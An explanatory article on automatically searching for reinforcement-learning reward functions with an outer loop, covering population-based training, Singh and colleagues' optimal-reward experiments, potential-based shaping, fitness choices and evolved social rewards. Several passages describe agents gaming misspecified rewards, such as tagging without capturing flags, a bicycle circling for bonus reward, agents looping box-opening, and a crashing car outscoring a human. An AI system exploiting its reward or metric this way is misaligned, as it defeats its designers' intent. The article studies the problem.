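# Searching for reward functions with an outer loop: evolution, meta-learning and language models

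## Rewards, fitness and the two training loops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and its learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Usually a person writes it, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, changes the rule and tries again. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% rated their own results as sub-optimal.

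Some systems revise reward functions automatically with an outer search, which proposes candidates, trains agents on them, scores the agents on a separate measure called fitness, and keeps the candidates whose agents scored best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave the idea its general form in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. DeepMind used a version of it to train agents to play the game Capture the Flag, and since 2023 the search has often used a language model to write reward functions as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, fits 14 published methods into a common program.

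### Why winning is a poor teacher

In Capture the Flag, two teams each guard a flag at their base. A player scores by carrying the opponents' flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a version built from the shooter Quake III Arena. Fifteen times a second, or 4,500 times a match, an agent receives the pixels of its first-person view and picks one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. Its policy, the rule that turns what it has observed into a choice of action, is a neural network.

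The learning algorithm does not count all rewards equally. It tries to maximise the expected discounted return,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Discounting makes learning steadier, because a reward that comes soon after an action is more likely to have something to do with it. Jaderberg and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At that setting a reward loses half its value for every 69 steps of delay, which is under five seconds of play.

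The obvious reward for this game is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, given when the match ends. This reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely. At the first step, the final reward has a weight of $0.99^{4500}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-20}$. A minute before the end, its weight is only about 0.0001. For nearly the whole match, the learning algorithm therefore gets almost the same number whether a win or a loss is coming.

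A higher discount factor would fix that part of the problem. At 0.9999, about 64% of the final reward still reaches the first step. But the agent would still have only one number to judge 4,500 decisions, and it couldn't tell which ones mattered. A beginner playing among beginners also wins or loses mostly for reasons unrelated to its own actions. In the DeepMind experiments, agents that had only the win signal learned nothing.

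The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra and more frequent reward that guides learning towards the rare one. Quake's scoreboard, for example, gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag, and 1 each for picking up the flag, returning it, or tagging any other opponent. With these points, feedback comes within seconds. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes this as normal practice, in which experts replace the true measure of a task with a denser reward designed ad hoc, because the true measure is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which is hard to learn from.

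Under the denser reward, six tags earn as much as one capture, so an agent could score well by tagging opponents without ever touching a flag. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) calls an added reward misspecified when the best policy for the combined reward may not be the best policy for the original one. The rules of the game don't determine whether a tag should earn 1 point or 0.2. The outer search makes this kind of choice instead of the programmer.

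### The nested problem

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions under consideration, and let $A_M(r)$ be the policy that comes out when the learning algorithm $A$ trains in environment $M$ on reward function $r$. Fitness, $F$, assigns one number to a trained policy. The problem is to find

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,F(A_M(r))\,\big].$$

The inner loop, written $A_M(r)$, is ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward. The outer loop is the search over $r$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is there because training involves chance, and two runs on the same reward can end in quite different policies. To estimate it, Singh and colleagues sample an environment, train an untrained agent on the candidate reward for its whole lifetime and record its fitness. They repeat this $N$ times and take the average.

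Fitness stays outside the inner loop. *R^2E* (2026), a system that evolves reward code, states this as a rule: the outer loop uses the task score to select rewards, and the inner learning algorithm neither observes nor optimises that score directly. Fitness therefore doesn't have to meet most of the requirements for a reward. It can be infrequent and need not be differentiable. For example, a win rate over a thousand matches can serve as fitness, though it would be useless as a step-by-step reward. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fitness is a validation score, which the outer loop uses to find rewards whose agents generalise beyond their training environments.

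The bilevel-shaping paper defines the result of the inner loop as the optimal policy for the shaped reward, while Ma and colleagues define it as $A_M(r)$, the policy the algorithm actually produces. The second definition is closer to what happens, since training stops when the budget runs out, whether or not the policy is optimal. It also means that the best reward depends on the learner, so a different $r$ may be best if the algorithm or the number of training steps changes.

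### Intent, fitness and reward

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a robot arm example to distinguish intent, fitness and reward, which are easy to confuse. The designer's intent is for the arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The fitness is the share of test episodes with a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. The arm trains only on the reward, which is the sum of three terms for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it up.

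The outer loop can correct a mismatch between reward and fitness. If a reward gives too much weight to reaching, the arm may learn to hover over the cube without grasping it. That reward then scores near-zero fitness, and the search discards it. The loop cannot correct a mismatch between fitness and intent, because it doesn't measure intent. If the arm holds the cube for two seconds while jerking about, the episode counts as a success, and further search on the same fitness will not remove the jerking.

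The original papers use different names for fitness. Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) call winning the match a "meta-reward", Ma and colleagues describe fitness as a ground-truth reward function, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mostly uses "benchmark score". A number is a reward if the inner loop learns from it, whatever its formula. One of the baselines in *Eureka*, for example, trains agents directly on the fitness function, which then serves as both reward and fitness.

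### Population-based training

Many outer loops use a procedure from biological evolution that requires only a ranking of candidates by fitness. They keep a population of candidates, drop the weakest (selection), replace them with copies of the strongest (copying), and make small random changes to the copies (mutation).

Population-based training, or PBT, applies the procedure to agents that are still learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, devised it at DeepMind to tune hyperparameters, the settings that a person normally fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate (how large a change each update makes). The weights inside a reward function are settings of the same sort. One of the 2017 experiments, on Atari games, already let PBT adjust how much an agent's internally generated reward counted. In the reinforcement-learning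 experiments the cycle ran like this:

1. *Train.* Between 10 and 80 agents learn in parallel, each with its own network weights and its own settings, for one to ten million steps.
2. *Compare.* Each agent's score is its average over its last ten episodes.
3. *Copy.* An agent in the bottom 20% discards its network weights and settings and takes those of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. *Perturb.* It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random.
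5. *Continue.* Training resumes from the copied weights, without a restart, until the next comparison.

One version replaces the 20% rule with a statistical test between two agents. The score in step 2 can differ from the function the agents train on, but the two should be correlated.

A toy problem from the same paper shows why copying helps. The fitness to be maximised is $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, which is highest when both coordinates are zero. The workers can train only on a substitute, $1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, which serves as the reward. Two workers start at (0.9, 0.9), one with $h = (1, 0)$ and the other with $h = (0, 1)$. Without copying, each worker drives one coordinate to zero and leaves the other unchanged, so both finish at a fitness of about 0.4. With PBT, the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly perturbs its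 own direction of travel, and the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain came from the copying and only a little from the perturbing.

The gains on real tasks were smaller but clear. Across 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation and memory games, PBT averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search with the same number of agents.

### Training every candidate from scratch

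The alternative is to train a new agent for each candidate reward. Singh and colleagues did this exhaustively, with 3,240 reward functions in one small grid world. *Eureka* generates 16 candidates a round for five rounds and repeats the search five times, so one task can take up to 400 training runs. A PBT search lasts only about as long as a single training run, because all its agents learn at once and none starts over.

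Training a new agent for each candidate reward takes more compute than population based training (PBT), but it measures the reward's effect more cleanly. Every agent has the same starting point and the same amount of training, so a difference in fitness comes from the reward or from chance. Under PBT, an agent's score also reflects network weights inherited from agents with other settings. PBT also produces an agent trained under a changing series of settings. When Jaderberg and colleagues (2017) fixed the final settings of a PBT run and used them for a whole new run, the results were worse than with the full series. The last reward of a PBT run may therefore be a poor choice for training an agent from scratch.

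PBT is also greedy, because it selects agents on their current score and ignores how much they might still improve. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger et al., 2025) compared it with random search on five simulated bodies, using 32 agents for each method. After 50 million steps, PBT was level or ahead on most of them. After a billion, it had fallen behind on four of the five, and on a two-legged walker it scored 3,870 against random search's 7,005. The learning rate accounts for part of this. Lowering it brings a quick gain, so PBT favours agents that lower it early, and these then settle into a mediocre way of moving. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) had already noted that good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much longer. PBT would presumably also favour a reward that speeds up the first stage of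 learning and hampers the rest.

In another test, Doulazmi and colleagues froze all the settings and let PBT copy only network weights. On some tasks it still beat the same number of agents training independently, so part of PBT's gain comes from copying the weights of agents that happened to explore well. An improvement under PBT is therefore weak evidence that the evolved settings or an evolved reward caused it, unless it is measured against a control run that copies weights without evolving anything.

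Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, report that the time agents train between comparisons can change the results of PBT substantially, and that no variant of PBT consistently beats the others. Their own version lengthens this interval, with a partial restart, whenever progress stalls.

### The order of decisions

The designer of such a search must first choose the fitness, because the search optimizes for it. The fitness can be a win rate, a success rate or a score on held-out environments. When no such score exists, some recent methods use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to rate recordings of the agent.

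The space of reward functions can be as small as four numbers, as in the grid world of Singh and colleagues. In Capture the Flag, it has one weight for each of 13 game events. *Eureka* allows any program that can read the simulator's variables. A larger space may hold better rewards, but it also holds many more bad ones, and telling them apart takes training runs.

The choice of search method depends on the space of reward functions and on how much compute each training run takes. Population-based training (PBT) suits rewards defined by a few numbers, when there is enough compute to train dozens of agents at once. Gradient methods need a reward with adjustable parameters and a differentiable learning update. A language model can search over rewards written as programs, given a text description of the task and environment.

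The last step is to check whether a reward's score was due to luck and whether the agents behave as intended. To check for luck, Ma and colleagues train five new agents on every final reward before they report a score. Checking for intended behavior usually requires someone to watch the agents. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated recordings on whether the agent had done the task and, separately, on whether it had done it in the way they expected.

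## Why an agent can do better on a reward that is not the goal

When fitness counts meals, an agent can end up eating more if it learns from a reward other than the obvious one of a point per meal. Singh and colleagues (2009) showed this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one on every step that the agent is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing to it. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. All the reward functions in the search that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. With rewards that valued drinking much more highly, the agent drank plenty but ate too little.

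With enough experience, the agent would have learned from a reward for food alone that drinking leads to eating, but it had only 75,000 steps. The thirst penalty built in that knowledge from the start, and the knowledge applies wherever the food and water are.

### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function for an agent $A$ as

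$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

This is the same nested problem, except that the environment $M$ is drawn from a probability distribution $P$. An agent that learns from $r$ in $M$ produces a history $h$, the complete record of what it observed and did in its lifetime. The fitness $F(h)$ depends on that whole record, so mistakes the agent makes while learning count against $r$. *Eureka* uses the same formulation but scores only the trained policy.

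The fitness-based reward, $r_F$, credits the agent with fitness as it earns it, for example one point per meal. The framework requires $\mathcal{R}_A$ to contain $r_F$. Because $r^*_A$ is the reward in $\mathcal{R}_A$ that leads to the highest expected fitness, expected fitness under $r^*_A$ can't be lower than under $r_F$.

The proof is trivial, and its guarantee is weak. The guarantee holds only on average, so an agent may still do worse with $r^*_A$ in a particular lifetime. It also holds only for the true optimum, whereas a real search estimates fitness from a limited number of runs and may settle on a reward that scored well by luck. The proof doesn't show whether $r^*_A$ is ever strictly better than $r_F$, so that has to be established by experiment.

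### The boxes experiment

The main experiment uses a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two identical boxes sit in two of the four corners, which gives six possible environments. The boxes don't move during an agent's lifetime. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat.

A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, at which point the food escapes. The agent must therefore open a closed box and eat on the next step to get a meal. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness and satiates the agent for one step.

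The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the discounted return from taking each action in each state. The reward functions in the search could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location. Seven combinations of hunger and box state can occur, so a reward function is a list of seven numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 such lists.

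They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition an agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always hold food. In the step condition it lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food at all in the first half, so no behaviour can raise fitness before step 10,000. These were the best rewards found:

| State | Constant: best reward | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best reward | Step: best fitness-based |
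|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

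In both conditions, the best reward function favors states with a half-open box when the agent is hungry. In the constant condition, these states get a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2. In the step condition, they get −0.01 while other hungry states get −0.05, so the agent still gains by opening a box.

Opening boxes earns a reward because it comes before every meal in all six environments. In the step condition, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps. The fitness-based reward is −0.01 in every state during this time, so it gives the agent no information about boxes. An agent with the best reward uses this time to learn where the boxes are and how to open them. As soon as food appears, it collects meals at a nearly constant rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward is only beginning to learn.

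With the best reward, the agent also learns to eat from both boxes by running back and forth between them, whereas the fitness-based agent mostly stays beside one and waits for it to close. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box is shorter, so running is usually faster than waiting. This behaviour fits the table, which gives a higher reward for eating when both boxes are open.

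With some of the other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less. Eating takes a step, so if the reward for a half-open box is too high relative to the reward for a meal, the agent collects more reward by leaving immediately for the next box. The search rejects such a reward because fitness counts only meals.

Part of the advantage over a plain "one point per meal" comes from a small penalty for being hungry, and is unrelated to the boxes. The Q-values start near zero, so the penalty makes everything the agent has tried look worse than what it hasn't, which drives it to explore. A reward of exactly zero for hunger lacks this effect and did far worse. Singh and colleagues therefore let the fitness-based reward take any two values, one for satiated and one for hungry, and the best reward still beat it. They also chose the closing probability of 0.1 so that running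 between boxes would be worthwhile. The experiment proves that a strict gain is possible, but it can't show how common such gains are in environments that nobody designed for the purpose.

### Looking for worms

The paper's second experiment has a more capable agent and a much larger gap. A bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it.

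This agent learns a model of the world by counting what followed each action, and at every step computes the best plan under that model. Its weakness is the assumption that what it currently observes is all there is to know. It keeps no record of which corridors it has just found empty. The candidate rewards have two weights:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right).$$

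The feature $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The count $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. The second term is 0 if the bird last did so one step ago, and $0.9\beta_c$ if it was ten steps ago.

With the fitness-based reward ($\beta_F = 1$, $\beta_c = 0$), the bird ate 1.1 worms on average in a lifetime of 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward, which had weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something the bird had not done recently, the bird ate 408.7 worms.

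The fitness-based bird does so badly because its model predicts food where the bird has found food before, and the bird gets stuck acting on that prediction. The best reward makes repetition unattractive without correcting the faulty model, so the bird keeps searching the corridors systematically. The small weight on eating is still necessary, because without it the bird would have no reason to eat a worm when it found one.

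### The gain comes from the agent's limits

In the boxes world, the agent's life is too short for Q-learning to converge, and in the worm world, the agent has a poor memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed as a general explanation that a separate reward helps because it makes up for limitations like these.

They tested the idea in a version of the worm world where the bird can see the worm. They limited how far ahead the bird could plan, from 0 to 9 steps, and searched for the best reward at each depth. At depth 0 the bird acts randomly, so no reward can help. Eight steps are enough to reach a worm from anywhere, and from that depth on the fitness-based reward is optimal. At the depths in between, the searched reward helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

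An agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward, because it can already find the behaviour with the highest possible fitness when fitness is its reward. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues cite, made a similar argument about people. Someone who fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, to care only about the number of their descendants, but someone without that understanding benefits from caring about food and sex as well.

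A good reward makes up for only part of an agent's limitations. In the world where the worm is hidden, Sorg and colleagues added an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked. It ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best reward. Better memory helped more than a better reward, but it requires a more complicated agent.

Which reward helps depends on how the agent is limited. In another grid, the middle of the map is a dark room whose two squares look the same to the agent. With the fitness-based reward, the agent kept walking in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward penalised places where the model's predictions had been wrong, so the agent took the long way round and ate 0.090 worms per step instead of 0.014. Sorg and colleagues also tried acrobot, a test problem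 in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every setting except the one where the agent's representation was too coarse to use it.

All these comparisons leave out the computing time spent finding the reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, objected that this time could have gone into a better agent. They built agents that adjust their own reward as they go, and counted the time this took as part of each agent's computing time. On a small foraging grid, the reward search was worthwhile when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to plan deeper on the original goal. In the board game Othello, the agents that also learned a reward did better than conventional ones given equal time. Their method for adjusting the reward came from *Reward Design via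 Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), which replaces exhaustive search with gradient steps.

### Potential-based shaping

There is an older and safer way to add rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer begins with a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, for instance a higher one nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

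$$f(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an endless lifetime with a bounded potential, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

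*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) cites the example of a simulated bicycle that went in circles because its designers gave it a bonus for riding towards its goal but no matching penalty for riding away. Potential-based shaping prevents this familiar failure because an agent that returns to where it started gains nothing from the added reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

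The searched rewards in the boxes world don't have this form. In the constant condition, a hungry agent gets 0.1 or 0.2 each time it opens a box, and no later penalty cancels this out, so it can accumulate reward by opening boxes in a loop. The formula for $r^*_A$ doesn't rule out such loops. The only evidence that they do no harm is that agents trained on the reward scored well in the environments and over the lifetimes used in the search.

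A designer could restrict the search to potential functions and keep the guarantee that the optimal plan won't change, but this gives up much of the benefit. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for a Q-learning agent, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial Q-values. Shaping is therefore an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites. In the step condition, the guess that boxes are valuable would have to last through 10,000 steps without food. The problem is worse in the world with hidden worms, where the guarantee is no use because the bird already follows the optimal plan under its faulty model, and that plan gets it stuck.

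### A good reward for whom?

Sorg's dissertation contains the clearest example of a reward that suits only one training budget. An agent lives on a grid with a supply of worms in one corner and a fish pond in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm past several barriers to the pond without eating it, which takes around 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

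For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function rewards the agent for eating worms and penalises it heavily for eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. The agent could learn to fish in that time, but too little of its life would remain for fishing to be worthwhile. At 26,000 steps, the best reward function instead penalises worms and rewards fish. An agent that keeps the 25,000-step reward for longer goes on eating worms, and the one trained on the 26,000-step reward overtakes it.

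The switching point also depends on the learner. When Sorg made the agent take random actions more often, it was more likely to eat the worm on the way to the pond, and worms remained the better target up to longer lifetimes. A search that tests candidates on short training runs can therefore choose a reward that limits the agent's performance in a long run, even if the fitness function and environment stay the same.

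The set of environments determines what a reward can usefully encode. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, expects an evolved reward to encode whatever stayed constant over many generations, and the agent to learn the rest. For example, boxes always hold the food, so the agent is rewarded for opening them, but it has to learn which corners they are in. Some of what a reward encodes is also useful in new environments. Sorg and colleagues took the reward found for the dark-room grid and used it in a grid where a fan blows the agent off course, an effect the agent's model also fails to capture. With this reward the agent earned 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for a reward searched for on the fan grid and 0.034 for the fitness-based reward. However, the test used the same agent, with the same kind of flaw in its model, and the two grids were closely related.

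The learner changes during training, so the best reward at the start may not be the best one later. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) works through a case in which the reward adapts to the learner's current policy. The agent starts by choosing actions at random, and the reward penalises only the worst one. Once the agent stops choosing that action, the reward also penalises the second worst.

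## Choosing the fitness that the outer loop maximizes

The outer loop scores a reward function by how well an agent trained on it performs, so the designer has to choose a training budget and a set of environments as well as a measure of performance.

Most outer loops measure one of four things:

| Fitness | Cost | Noise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Low, because a program scores each test episode | Chance in training and in the test episodes | Anything the formula doesn't mention, such as style |
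| Win rate | Many matches and a supply of opponents | One match gives only a win, a loss or a draw | How the agent wins, and how it would do against other opponents |
| Human preference | People must watch recordings in every round | Raters disagree and watch only a few clips of each agent | Whatever a short clip doesn't show |
| Survival | A whole population over many generations | Births and deaths are partly luck | Anything that doesn't affect survival or reproduction |

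Win rate has the further problem that a ranking can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Task success is the usual fitness when a formula can measure it. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) defines three such formulas. In one, a simulated hand scores 1 if it opens a door within 50 steps, 0.5 if it takes 400, and 0 if the door stays shut. In another, a humanoid scores its average forward speed over 1,000 steps, or 0 if it falls, so a natural run and a flailing one at the same speed get the same score.

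The third formula, for driving, combines speed, distance from the planned path and collisions. In a test with heavy traffic, a car trained on the best reward from the search lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Yet the car scored 0.68 on the formula and the human 0.75. Crashing evidently lowered the score only slightly, although avoiding crashes was part of the task.

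### Individual or group fitness

When several agents learn together, the designer must also decide whose performance counts toward fitness. Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested this choice in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), using two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Both are social dilemmas, in which a group does best if everyone cooperates but each player has a reason not to.

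*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines a social dilemma using $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$, the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when $k$ of the $N$ players cooperate. A game must meet three conditions. Universal cooperation must pay better than universal defection, so $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$. It must also pay better than being a lone cooperator whom the others exploit. Finally, defectors must earn more than cooperators, $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$, when few players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. The dilemma is intertemporal if defecting is the best choice over a short enough horizon and the harm to the group comes later.

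Five players share a grid for 1,000 steps, and each apple is worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a separate aquifer is fairly clean, and at the start it is too dirty for any to grow. Cleaning earns nothing and takes a player away from the apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. A player can also give up one point to tag another, who then loses 50.

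Wang and colleagues trained each agent on its own points plus an internal reward, which a small neural network computes:

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\big).$$

The input $\mathbf{f}_i$ holds one number for each of the five players, with the agent's own number first, and $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. Evolution adjusts the 14 numbers in $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. In the more successful version, a player's input is a fading total of its recent points,

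$$e^t = 0.975\,e^{t-1} + r^t,$$

so an apple loses half its weight after about 27 steps. The network can then compare players who eat at different moments. Another version used each player's estimate of its future points instead. It did worse and was less stable, probably because these estimates are poor early in training.

The search was population-based training with 50 agents, and Wang and colleagues compared three ways of organising it.

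Under individual selection, every agent has its own reward network, plays with random partners, and has its own score as its fitness. In Cleanup, the group's total stayed at 0, as it did for agents with no reward network. In Harvest, the result was only moderately better than the 400 points that agents without a reward network get by picking apples as fast as they can. If an agent's internal reward makes it clean the aquifer, the other four eat the apples, and population-based training then copies those four.

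Assortative matchmaking keeps individual fitness but puts similar agents in the same match. Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how much they had recently cleaned in Cleanup, or by how far their score fell below the group's average in Harvest. Groups matched this way scored very well in both games when agents had individual reward networks, but the matchmaking made no difference without those networks. The method also requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is, which is rarely available.

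For shared reward networks, Wang and colleagues kept policies and reward networks in separate populations. In each match, the five players have different policies but use the same reward network, drawn at random. A policy's fitness is still its own player's score, but the reward network's fitness is the group's total score. A reward that makes players clean no longer puts them at a disadvantage against players with a different reward, because everyone in the match has the same one.

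With random partners, shared reward networks did as well as assortative matchmaking and as well as a reward that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand. That reward penalises a player for earning less than the others and, much more lightly, for earning more. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the hand-designed reward's group scores as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. Shared reward networks therefore raised the group's total from 0 to roughly 275 in Cleanup and from 400 to roughly 750 in Harvest.

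The evolved reward weights also differed between the games, and a designer could hardly have guessed them in advance. In Cleanup, one of the network's two hidden units had almost no weight, and agents only needed to find other players' points rewarding. In Harvest, both units had large weights with opposite signs.

Wang and colleagues did not test individual reward networks with the group's total as fitness, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from sharing the network and how much from scoring the group.

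A group total also doesn't reflect how the points are divided. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* tested agents that learned directly from a mixture of their own points and everyone else's. In Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 left at least one player with nothing. In Harvest, the total can go up when one agent fails to learn, because one fewer player is stripping the trees. Researchers discard such runs. One remedy is to multiply the total by $1-G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all players earn the same.

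*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a level between the individual and the group. An agent would earn a point for every living genotype related to its own, weighted by how many genes they share. Agents would learn from this reward directly, so the method would not need a separate fitness.

### Selection by birth and death

A designer can also leave out the score and let agents with poor rewards die. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a flat world where agents look for food. Each agent learns from the reward

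$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of food items it eats at step $t$ and $|a_t|$ is the strength of its movement. Eating adds one unit of energy, and living and moving use energy up. An agent is more likely to die when it is old or short of energy, and more likely to have a child when it has plenty. The child gets 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of the two reward weights. It does not get the parent's policy, so it has to learn to feed itself from the reward it inherited.

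The weights started close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was positive for almost every agent in all five runs, and mostly above 4 out of a maximum of 10. The weight on movement was slightly negative in three runs, as expected when movement costs energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborn agents, which would otherwise get no useful signal before their first meal.

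This kind of selection shapes only the reward weights that matter for survival in the particular world. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents lived for 120,668 steps on average instead of 6,310, and the weight on food rarely became large. When Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food that drains energy, the weight on it was positive in most runs. Eating the poison harmed the agents, but they presumably valued normal food enough to survive anyway.

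The designer still controls a great deal by setting the energy costs and the food supply, which replace the fitness formula. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the cost of movement, the population died out in all ten test runs. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) uses a similar simulation with predators and prey, whose inherited rewards also depend on what their sensors detect.

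Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use a different survival rule for reward programs that a language model writes. Their system has no target task. It trains one policy per reward and then tests every policy on every reward. If $F[i,j]$ is the score of policy $i$ on reward $j$, reward $i$ survives only if

$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \quad\text{and}\quad F[i,i] > F[\text{random},i].$$

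The rule eliminates rewards that an agent cannot learn within the training budget, and rewards on which a policy trained for something else does better than one trained for that reward. With a simulated cheetah, the rule led to running backwards, crawling and jumping on the spot.

The rule doesn't require these behaviours to be useful, so Bolouri and colleagues tested their usefulness separately on ten card-handling tasks chosen beforehand. A controller learned to switch between 15 saved policies. After 10,000 episodes, it beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in 62% of comparisons. This result doesn't count the computation needed to evolve the 15 policies, which is worthwhile only if there are enough later tasks to use them on.

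### Tasks without a usable metric

For some tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Hazra and colleagues argue that anyone able to design a good fitness measure could design a good reward just as easily. Win rate is a counterexample, but their argument is fair for tasks like considerate driving, where success itself is hard to define.

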